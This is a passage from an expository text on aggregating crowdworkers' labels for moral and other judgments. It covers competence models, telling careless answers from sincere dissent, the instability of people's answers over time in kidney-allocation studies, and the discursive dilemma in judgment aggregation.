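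If the project had recruited two people from the first group and three from the second, the same steps would have produced the opposite label with the same confidence. If the researchers had chosen acts so that the groups disagreed on 60 of the 100, the smaller group's accuracy would be 40%, and the model would count its members' answers as evidence against the labels they chose. Choosing different people or questions can therefore change the contributors' estimated competence even when their moral judgment stays the same.

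A project can avoid this circularity by fixing the labels of some items in advance and scoring contributors on those, as MACE and GLAD both allow. An expert can supply such labels for a smile or a sentence, but for a moral question somebody has to decide what the right answer is, so competence then measures agreement with whoever decided.

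## How can careless answers be told from sincere dissent?

Competence scores rise with agreement, so a project that discounts or removes low scorers may lose a sincere moral view along with careless answers, which researchers often call spam.

Suppose contributors judge acts as wrong or acceptable, and everyone gives the answer they believe 95% of the time. A minority disagrees with the majority on a quarter of the acts. Its members give the majority's answer 95% of the time on the other acts but only 5% of the time on the disputed ones. A model that allows one correct label per act estimates their competence at about 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725. The weight of each of their votes falls from ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to ln(0.725/0.275) = 0.97, so one member of the majority narrowly outvotes three members of the minority. The lower weight applies to every act, including those on which both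 groups agree.

Careless people can get exactly the same score. Someone who answers half of the acts as reliably as everyone else and clicks at random on the rest also matches the majority view 72.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5). So does someone who always presses "acceptable", if the majority finds 72.5% of the acts acceptable. Other comparisons do separate these people:

| Contributor | Matches the majority view | Agrees with another person of the same kind | Gives the same answer when asked again |
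|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere dissenter | 72.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Clicks at random half the time | 72.5% | 60% | 60% |
| Always presses "acceptable" | 72.5% | 100% | 100% |

Random clicking produces inconsistent answers, but giving the same answer to every question looks even more consistent than sincere dissent. Dawid and Skene's full error tables would reveal this pattern, because the person's answer stays the same whatever the correct label is, but a single competence score would not.

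Keeping everyone's answers has a drawback too, because careless answers can make a view that hardly anyone holds look like the view of a sizeable minority. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a poll from December 2023 in which one in five young Americans appeared to think that the Holocaust is a myth. It was an opt-in poll, for which pollsters often pay people recruited online. According to UnHerd, the polling organisation Pew Research Center put the real figure closer to 3%. If 3% of people hold a belief and 18% of respondents say yes to everything, about 20% will appear to hold it.

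Careless answers also cluster in particular groups. In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24% claimed to have one, compared with 2% of the others. Some respondents may claim to belong to a group to get past screening questions and collect a reward. Researchers looking for a small group's distinctive views may therefore find an unusually high share of careless answers there.

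### CrowdTruth

CrowdTruth is a set of scoring rules that tries not to blame contributors for difficult items. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, define scores for items, contributors and answer options that depend on one another. An item's quality is the average agreement between pairs of people who judged it. A contributor's quality is a product:

quality of i = (average agreement with each other person) × (average agreement with everyone else's pooled answers)

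Both averages give more weight to items with higher quality scores, and the first also gives more weight to people with higher quality scores. The calculation starts every score at 1 and updates them all until they stop changing.

If 19 people call an act wrong and one calls it acceptable, 171 of the 190 pairs agree in the first round, so the item's quality is 0.9. The lone dissenter's agreement with the others is zero. If ten people split evenly over another act, its quality is only 0.44, and each person agrees with four of the other nine. Each comparison on the first act counts about twice as much as one on the second. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) uses the same two cases to explain why CrowdTruth penalises a lone dissenter heavily and people on either side of an even split much less.

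This penalty makes sense if lone answers are usually mistakes, but if the dissent is sincere, it falls most heavily on the rarest views. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement between individuals could help to identify "communities of thought", but each contributor's score averages that agreement over everyone, so agreement within a small community adds little to its members' scores.

### Testing the filters on known careless contributors

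To test a filter, researchers need data in which somebody has already identified the careless contributors. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two usable. The other 20 had no record of who was careless, no longer included those people's answers, or had only one person removed.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the first usable dataset. In the part that Fleisig and colleagues used, 123 people in the United States judged whether each of 350 chatbot conversations was safe. Aroyo and colleagues flagged 19 of these people for low-quality work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

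The second dataset comes from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), which reports a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about pay, privacy and how employers treat them. Huang and colleagues identified careless respondents mainly by reading their answers to compulsory free-text questions. The test used 16 questions with seven-point scales, and 40 of the 207 people counted as careless. Neither dataset contains judgments about whether acts are right or wrong, but attentive people can sincerely disagree in both.

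Fleisig and colleagues gave every contributor four scores: MACE's competence estimate, CrowdTruth's quality score, average Cohen's kappa with everyone else and, for comparison, a random score. They then removed the lowest scorers, a few more each time, and checked how well this separated the flagged people from the others.

The filters did poorly. A researcher who called nobody careless would be right about 104 of the 123 people who rated conversations (85%) and 167 of the 207 survey respondents (81%). On the survey, no filter beat that baseline. On the conversations, MACE and kappa beat it only when they removed fewer than 10% of people, and they did best at 2–4% (two to five people). CrowdTruth quickly fell below it.

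Removing more people also distorted the results. For each item, Fleisig and colleagues measured the gap between the remaining contributors' average label and the average among people who had not been careless. This gap grew under every method they tested once more than about 5% of people were removed. MACE, kappa and CrowdTruth also tended to reduce the variety of answers to each item, CrowdTruth most of all, which made contributors look more unanimous. Removing fewer than 5% avoids most of this distortion but leaves most careless people in. Among the 123 people who rated conversations, 5% is about six, so at least 13 of the 19 flagged people would remain even if every removal were correct.

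Most careless contributors had answer patterns and scores much like everyone else's. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. CrowdTruth and kappa are better suited to catching random answers, as a test with simulated contributors confirmed. Both filters, along with MACE, were good at finding simulated contributors who clicked at random. When the simulated contributors always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE found all of them among the conversation ratings but failed on the survey, because most survey questions had the same most common answer and the fixed answers therefore matched the labels that MACE estimated to be correct.

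The finding that recognisable careless people give fixed answers is partly circular. The pattern is clearest in the data of Aroyo and colleagues, who had flagged people partly for giving the same label throughout. The finding that most of the flagged people blended in is more secure, because it held even though fixed answering was one of the grounds for flagging them.

A filter that mistakes dissent for carelessness could make a sincere worker lose pay and future jobs, as well as influence on the data. If an employer on Mechanical Turk rejects a piece of work, the worker isn't paid for it and their approval rate falls. Many employers admit only workers with very high approval rates, and some researchers recommend a minimum of 99%. At that minimum, someone who has completed 100 tasks can have only one rejection.

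### A separate label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE, which allows only one correct label per item, by giving each item i a separate label Tᵢₖ for each group k of contributors. All possible labels are equally likely at the start. As in MACE, contributor j is attentive with probability θⱼ (j's competence) and otherwise answers from habit. An attentive contributor gives their own group's label.

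Fitting the model therefore estimates each contributor's competence and each group's label for every item. Members of a minority that disagrees with the majority on a quarter of the acts no longer get lower competence estimates for disagreeing, because the model compares them with one another.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which 150 contributors, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, labeled 500 items. Each item had two possible labels and got five answers. They varied how often the groups disagreed, from never to always, and the average rate of carelessness, from 0 to 25%. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two related models recovered the majority's labels well, but they got more of the minority's labels wrong as the groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its competence estimates correlated with the contributors'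 true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

The minority still did worse than the majority, and its accuracy fell by an average of 4.22% as carelessness rose from 0 to 25%. The main reason is a lack of data. With five contributors drawn at random, about a third of the items get no answer from a minority that makes up a fifth of the pool. NUTMEG can fill such a gap by averaging the minority's estimated labels on other items to which the majority gave the same label. The result is a guess about the minority's view that relies partly on the majority's view.

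In a further simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and the carelessness rate was 10%. Reaching 92% accuracy on the minority's labels took five answers per item when the minority made up 30% of contributors, and would have taken more than 15 when it made up 10%. Recruiting more members of a small group is therefore more efficient than collecting more answers from everyone.

These simulations suited NUTMEG because everyone in a group shared one set of labels, as the model assumes. The simulated careless contributors clicked at random, so the results do not show how NUTMEG handles the fixed answers that Fleisig and colleagues found. When the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, so a small estimated difference is weak evidence of a real one.

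Ivey and colleagues then used real ratings of how polite or offensive texts were. They ran NUTMEG separately with groups defined by gender, age, race and education, and trained a language model to predict each group's answers. For politeness, the model predicted new contributors' ratings more closely than models trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or every individual's answers. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. They take this to mean that people did not disagree systematically by group about what was offensive. Raters might still have disagreed in ways that these four categories did not capture.

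The method's drawback is that someone has to choose the groups. If a researcher divides contributors by gender but they disagree because of religion, each gender is assigned the label its religious majority prefers, and the dissenters in both again look incompetent. Contributors may also give false information about their groups. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 52% of workers said that questions about age make them answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said so about gender.

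Even accurate categories may explain only part of the disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that gender and race had significant effects in four datasets on toxic language and hate speech, but warns that such datasets may contain too little information to analyze contributors' behavior thoroughly.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups contributors by how much they agree with one another. This avoids asking for personal details and can find divisions that nobody anticipated. However, people who always press the same button agree with each other perfectly, so they too can form a group. Before treating a group as a school of thought, a researcher would have to rule out that its members gave the same answer every time.

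### Asking for reasons

When nobody else in the data shares a dissenter's view, a reason can distinguish that person from a careless contributor. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked for reasons in a language task with 500 items. Four contributors decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 pairs of labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

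Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if everyone who chose it later rejected their own reason. In one item, people compared the statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with a second statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two people answered that the first statement didn't settle whether the second was true. One saw a contradiction because the price was "5 or 6 cents, not $5", but rejected this reason on rereading it. The contradiction label therefore counts as an error, although two of the other three people accepted the reason.

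The choice of judge affects how much disagreement remains:

| Labels kept | Pairs of labels and reasons | Different labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose own author still accepts the reason | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those whose reason at least two of the other three accept | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Approval by others produces the highest agreement, but on moral questions it would bring back majority rule, since people may reject a reason because they reject the values behind it. Relying on the author's second judgement better protects a lone dissenter.

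The study also shows that an unusual label is often not an error. An earlier project had collected 100 crowd workers' answers to each of the same items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked their contributors' labels by how few of these workers had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Rare labels were therefore more likely to be errors, but for each of the other 65, at least one person who had given the label still accepted their own reason for it.

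The method has limits as a test of moral dissent. People read everyone's reasons before judging their own again, so someone who rejects their own reason may have been persuaded by others rather than have made a careless mistake. A coherent reason for a cruel view can show that the contributor was paying attention, but not that the view is right. The work took each person about 41 hours, or some 20 minutes of combined labour per item. The four contributors were graduate students and one of the researchers, not anonymous workers with a financial motive to hurry.

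*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examines disagreement over labels that describe how sentences connect. People other than the original labelers mark the cues behind each label, and the researchers use these cues to estimate how much disagreement comes from different interpretations and how much from mistakes.

### Items, persons and occasions

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as survey researchers treat interviews, as a measurement that contains error. They divide the error that contributor i makes on item j on occasion t into three parts:

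error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The item part, βⱼ, is large when a story confuses everyone. The person part, ρᵢ, covers lasting tendencies such as strictness or a lack of expertise. The occasion part, σᵢⱼₜ, covers temporary influences such as tiredness. If people hold different views, Chew and colleagues add a term, δᵢⱼ, for the difference between the label person i believes is correct and the shared view. This difference is not an error, because person i means to give that answer.

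The division does not directly identify careless people. Random clicking would mostly add to the occasion part, but always pressing the same button is a lasting tendency, so it would count toward the person part, as sincere strictness does.

Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a single shared truth fits a task. It needs data like those of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, in which people judge one another's reasons. The test models the probability that judge k accepts the label and reason that contributor i gave for item j:

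log-odds of acceptance = constant + contributor effect + judge effect + item effect + pair effect

The pair effect is high when k accepts i's reasoning more often than their general tendencies would suggest. If there is one shared truth, most of the variation should come from items, because people fail on the same hard cases. If people hold different truths, much more of the variation should come from contributors and pairs than from items, because like-minded people accept each other's reasons.

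On the 500 language items, the variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for contributors. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a shared one. They also point to a second analysis, in which the chance that people later rejected their own labels varied greatly between people but hardly at all between items. On ambiguous items, people departed from the consensus more often but were less likely to reject their own labels.

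The test results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Items varied four times as much as pairs, and contributors hardly varied. Judges varied most, but this may show only that some people approve of reasons more readily than others. Only four people took part, and in four of the 16 pairs someone judged their own work, so a habit of approving one's own reasons would also increase the pair variance. Chew and colleagues warn that two people may agree regularly because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. They call the test evidence for different truths, not proof, and have tried it only on this one task. Applying it to moral judgments would require many more contributors.

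### Evidence that does not depend on agreement

Other evidence of carelessness comes from how people work and not from whether they share the consensus. These checks differ in which kinds of carelessness they can catch:

| Check | Random clicking | Always the same answer | Sincere dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with two options and an obvious answer | Fails about half | Fails about half, if the correct answers are balanced | Passes |
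| The same question twice | Often contradicts the first answer | Passes | Usually passes |
| Time taken | Often very short | Often very short | Usually normal |
| Written reason | Often empty or irrelevant | Often empty or irrelevant | Relevant |

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) combined the first two checks. Nine people, three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects, judged whether 6,731 YouTube comments were sexist. The researchers hid 450 comments with clear answers among the rest, and every contributor got at least 95.3% of them right. When 96 comments reappeared in a later batch, contributors gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time on average. Even so, the three people who judged each comment disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

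Self-contradiction alone cannot explain that much disagreement. If all three people were equally likely to call a given comment sexist, the chance that they would split would be 1.5 times the chance that one of them would contradict an earlier answer. With a contradiction rate of 6.6%, about 10% of comments would be contested. The measured rate may be too low because people remembered some of their earlier answers, but the true rate would have to be about 23% to account for all the disagreement. It is more likely that contributors had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. In the Moroccan group, one person called 33.2% of comments sexist and another 55.3%.

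However, Bazaid and Zubiaga selected these contributors after three pilot rounds. They tightened the entry requirements after the first round because some participants' answers had differed markedly from the others', so agreement played some part in the selection. The high scores show that attentive people can disagree often, but they don't show how common carelessness is in an open crowd.

A project that tests attention with a moral question whose answer seems obvious, such as whether an act is wrong, may exclude people who paid attention but have unusual values. It can avoid this by asking about the facts of a story, such as who shut the door on whom.

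Response time is easy to record but easy to manipulate. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of workers said that when a task sets a minimum time, they spend the extra time on other things, and 22.4% said that an employer had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Someone with firm views may also answer a moral question quickly because they find it easy. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work for its timing unless it was done faster than is humanly possible.

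Careless respondents in the same survey were easiest to spot from their free-text answers, but language models have weakened this check because a fluent explanation is now poor evidence that a person has read the item. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a text-summarising task.

The items offer further evidence, because random clicking does not depend on a text's content. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict from an argument's text whether four contributors would disagree about the values behind it. The model's average F1 was 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for random guesses. Random clicking alone could not have produced such predictable disagreement, but ambiguous wording could have. So could fixed answering, where one person always marks a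 value as absent and therefore disagrees with the others whenever the text leads them to see it.

No single check separates all three kinds of contributor, so it is safer to remove people only when several independent signs support removal. Fleisig and colleagues likewise recommend adding timing, past approval rates and questions with known answers to any filter that looks only at labels. A project that keeps the original answers can also report its results with and without the suspected contributors to show whether the conclusion depends on removing them.

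### Coordinated false answers

The filters described so far are designed to catch people who want to finish quickly. People who want to change the result can read every item, pass the attention checks and supply sensible reasons. If one person controls several accounts, or a group agrees on its answers in advance, the matching answers raise each account's estimated competence. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, CrowdTruth and kappa failed to remove contributors who all gave the most common answer, and those contributors were not even trying to support a particular view.

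Allowing several labels per item does not solve this problem. If the accounts all claim to belong to the same small group, NUTMEG may treat their answers as that group's view, and a method that groups people by agreement may identify them as an unusually coherent cluster.

Too much agreement between accounts can be a warning sign. Two sincere people with the same views and 95% reliability would judge 100 acts identically only about once in 20,000 times. But someone organising several accounts can avoid detection by varying a few answers on each. A researcher then needs evidence other than the moral judgments to find out whether different people control the accounts.

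## What if the same person gives different answers?

Attentive people, like careless ones, can give different answers when asked the same question again. This response instability differs from accepting two statements that cannot both be true. Researchers who ask each question only once cannot tell a firm conviction from an answer that would have changed two days later.

For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five others. They asked the same questions again 6–8 days later, with the characters' names changed. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". In 14% of cases the second answer fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the first. More than half of the participants (54%) reversed at least one judgment, so a few erratic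 people could not have caused all the reversals.

### Choices between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, extended this work to the paired choices that AI projects often collect. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to judge 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. Many people dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 people in the two studies who gave at least 300 answers.

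Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability for each person and item:

response stability = (times the person gave their more common answer) / (times they judged the item)

Someone who chose patient A seven times out of ten has a response stability of 0.7, the share of times they gave their more common answer. The lowest possible value is 0.5, but a person who tossed a coin would average about 0.62 over ten presentations, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. The measure also ignores the order of the answers, so seven As followed by three Bs give the same value as seven As with three Bs scattered among them. If the order were random, the three Bs would all come last only once in 120 times, so a run like that suggests a lasting change.

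In the larger study, response stability was 99% or higher on the three pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86–88% on the three that divided people. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Accidental selections explain little of this inconsistency, because people had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because on one of the divisive pairs people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds).

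When people answer the same question inconsistently, their group looks more divided than it is. Suppose that 79% of people usually prefer one patient, and that everyone departs from their usual answer 12% of the time. The share of answers favouring that patient is then 0.79 × 0.88 + 0.21 × 0.12, or about 72%. This roughly matches one of the divisive pairs, where 72% of answers favoured one patient and people departed from their usual answer 12% of the time.

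### A larger study with harder choices

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with more people and more features. Each patient had eight:

- number of child dependants
- years of life the transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- hours of work per week expected after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
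- chance of rejecting the kidney

Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the easiest two, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. In the hardest two, four features favoured each patient. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. People who stay in a long study may be more careful than those who leave. If so, the results understate how often people in an ordinary crowd would change their answers.

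On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often on the harder pairs. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 34–38% of the time over six to ten presentations of the same pair, so 20% is more than half the rate expected by chance.

To measure how hard a pair was for a particular person, Keswani and colleagues fitted a linear Bradley-Terry model to that person's answers on the other pairs. With βF as the person's weight on feature F, and AF and BF as the two patients' values,

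difficulty = −|ΣF βF (AF − BF)|

Difficulty is zero when the two patients' scores tie and becomes more negative as the gap between them grows. People changed their answers more often on pairs that were difficult for them. They also changed them more often if they used many features, and somewhat more often if they took longer to decide.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability is not just random noise. The link between instability and difficulty is weak evidence for this, because random noise would also produce it. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person whose values and amount of noise stay the same picks the higher-scoring of two patients 95% of the time when the scores differ by 3, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

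### Changes in the fitted models

Besides checking whether answers to repeated items change, researchers can use a person's other answers to see whether their priorities change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then used the models to predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the agreement between the predictions of a person's models from two sessions, corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa.

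A model fitted to only 60 answers is imprecise, so model stability can be low even when the person has not changed. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by simulating people who each followed one fixed rule without error. Models from different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 80% for real people. Models of different real people agreed on about 74%. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change how they decide, but a real person with fixed priorities who wavers on close cases would also fall short of 88%.

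The timing of the sessions is better evidence of change. In the larger study, the models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Constant noise would not produce this pattern, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Keswani and colleagues also split participants at the median on both measures. The 147 people who were stable on both relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both used more features, and their fitted weights changed from session to session. Some of that change could come from noisy answers, which make the weights harder to estimate.

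The unstable group was harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more time passed after training.

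### A limit on prediction

Some of this error would remain however good the model was. If someone chooses A with probability 0.7 each time, a model does best by always predicting A, and it will still be wrong 30% of the time. More generally, if p is the probability that a person chooses A on a given item, the highest achievable accuracy is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over the items. A model could do better only if it had data on what made the answers vary, such as tiredness or the order of the questions.

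Researchers often compare a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers. This benchmark is useful, but it is lower than the highest accuracy a model can reach. For example, a person who chooses A with probability 0.7 repeats an earlier answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had 1,052 American adults answer a long social survey twice, two weeks apart. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 72.8% of their answers when given an interview with each person and their replies to other questions. A smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. If every question had only two options, the limit on prediction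 accuracy would be between 79.5% and about 88%. Many questions had more options, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a good part of the remaining error comes from people changing their answers.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gives a related estimate for 2,058 people who answered 49 survey items twice, about four weeks apart. After the average answer to each item was subtracted, the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.61. Under the paper's statistical model, this means that 61% of the variance in how people depart from the average is stable. The other 39% is what Chew and colleagues call the occasion part of the error, and knowing more about the person's lasting views would not help predict it. Neither survey dealt only with moral questions.

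### Reflection and fatigue

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans to find out how people decide. They showed each person three pairs of kidney patients and asked them to explain which patient they chose in each pair. Participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues had often changed their answers on two of these pairs.

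Four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work, but then treated it as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Four wanted more information about the patients. Someone who makes different assumptions about missing details each time can give different answers without changing their values. Two had no clear strategy, or seemed to switch strategy from one pair to the next. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so these cases show how an answer can change, but not how often each cause would change answers in a repeated survey.

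A project team would want to keep changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but it may not be able to tell them apart from the choices alone. Suppose a person choosing between patients starts by weighing dependants, waiting time and years of life gained, and by the fifth session looks only at years of life. They may have concluded that nothing else should count, or they may be tired and saving effort. Either way, they choose the patient who would gain more years, so the recorded choices are the same. Further sessions could show that the change lasted, but that wouldn't rule out boredom, which can also last. People may also learn from the work. One labelling professional told Harvey and colleagues that "your understanding of the construct will change" as you label data.

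Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires other evidence, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried three kinds. They brought 241 of their participants back for a third round.

First, people who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it again in the third, whereas a change made for a reason should usually last. Second, tests of open-mindedness and reflection showed no consistent link with reversals, although reflective people should change their minds more often. Third, when the researchers asked people directly, those who said that thinking or talking about a dilemma had changed their mind accounted for only about 19% of reversals.

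None of these tests is decisive. People forget why they changed an answer, and if many people in a group often switch answers, it could be hard to detect the others who changed once for a good reason. Together, though, the tests make it unlikely that reflection caused most of the reversals in these dilemmas over two weeks. Reflection could explain more of the reversals in kidney choices, since people have more features to learn about and more chances to notice what they care about.

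### Reconciling one person's answers

A project that has asked someone the same question several times needs a rule for what to do with the answers. The rules can disagree. Take the person who chose A seven times and then B three times:

| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the person's own answers | A | One lasting view, plus random errors |
| Share of answers | 70% A | The variation reflects a weak preference |
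| Latest answer | B | Later answers are better informed |
| Answer after reflection | Whatever the person settles on | Reflection reveals or improves the person's view |
| Lower weight | A, but counted less | Inconsistent people tell us less |
| "Undecided" option | Possibly neither | People know when they are undecided, and the analyst knows what they mean by it |

The majority rule works well if its assumption holds. If someone chooses A with probability 0.7, a single answer is A 70% of the time, while the majority of five independent answers is A 84% of the time. This takes five times as many questions, and the gain shrinks if people remember their earlier answers. Keeping the share of each answer avoids declaring one of them the true one, but it does not distinguish fatigue from real ambivalence.

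*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) uses a less extreme version of the latest-answer rule, giving recent choices more weight in training. Its method beat the standard one on data where preferences had shifted and matched it where they had not. Those tests cannot show whether a shift should count. If people simplify their choices as they get tired, the method gives the most weight to the answers they gave when they were most tired.

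A more direct approach is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by after reflection, and why. The interviews suggest that explaining a choice leads some people to notice considerations they had missed. But people may also pick an answer just to look consistent, and how the researcher presents the conflict could influence which one they pick.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the case for lower weight in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey respondents often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight. When they removed highly inconsistent contributors from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped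 for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any sizeable group would flip some close votes, but the figure shows that excluding inconsistent contributors can change a substantial share of verdicts.

In the kidney data, however, the most consistent participants tended to rely on fewer features. Giving them more influence would favour people who decide by a single consideration over those who try to balance several. It would also discount answers to close cases, which best show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, as Boerstler and colleagues note. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves distinguish having no opinion from forming one on the spot, and would keep some answers formed on the spot.

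An "undecided" option lets people report their hesitation instead of showing it through contradictory answers. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group had to choose a patient, and the other could also choose to flip a coin. In the first group, the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes. In the second, 30% of the answers were coin flips. The more popular patients' share in that group is 89% if the analyst discards the coin flips, and 77% if each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Neither figure matches the 83% from the first group, so a coin flip is not equivalent to an abstention or an evenly split vote.

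The experiments also show that a consistent answer can hide indecision. When two patients differed only in whether they had three or four drinks a week, people who had to choose between them overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker. Most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. Someone forced to choose might pick the lighter drinker every time and still think that one drink should not decide who gets a kidney.

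Others may choose the coin flip because both patients have a strong claim, or because they do not want to be responsible for the decision. McElfresh and colleagues compared several mathematical models of indecision and found that none fitted everybody. More specific options could help separate the reasons. In tests on language models, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "Both patients are too similar". An analyst would learn from the first answer that the person sees two strong claims, and from the second that the person sees no difference worth acting on.

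## How are logically incompatible judgments reconciled?

One person may contradict an earlier answer because of tiredness or a change of mind. A group can contradict itself even if every member is consistent and never wavers. Suppose that an act is blameworthy if and only if it did harm and the person who did it meant to do harm. Three contributors accept this rule and apply it correctly:

| | Did it do harm? | Did the person mean to? | Is it blameworthy? |
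|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben thinks the harm was an accident, and Clara thinks the person tried to do harm and failed. If a project takes a majority vote on each question, it concludes that the act did harm, that the person meant to do harm and that the act is not blameworthy. This combination breaks the rule, and none of the three contributors believes it.

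Models such as Dawid and Skene's do not prevent this, because they also settle each question separately. If they estimate that all three contributors are equally competent, they return the same contradictory answers.

### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars first studied this problem in courts with several judges. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) describes their example, in which a defendant is liable if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. A majority of the judges accepts each condition separately, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

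The general problem is known as the discursive dilemma, and it can be more extreme than this. In an example from *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions. Each condition therefore has majority support, but all three employees reject the sacrifice.

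Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves which linking rules majority voting never breaks when an odd number of people vote and each of them follows the rule. They are the rules that can be written as a list of conditions, each with at most two parts joined by "or". "If the act broke a promise, it was wrong" is such a rule, because it means "the act broke no promise, or it was wrong". For the majority result to break it, one majority would have to say that the act broke a promise and another that it was not wrong. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one person, who would then have broken the rule too.

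Three majorities may have no voter in common, so majority voting can produce judgments that violate the rule about blame, which includes the three-part condition "no harm, or no intent, or blameworthy". The same can happen in a project that asks for a verdict and for two or more reasons that jointly determine it.

### List and Pettit's theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of the following conditions if the questions include two independent statements and whether both are true:

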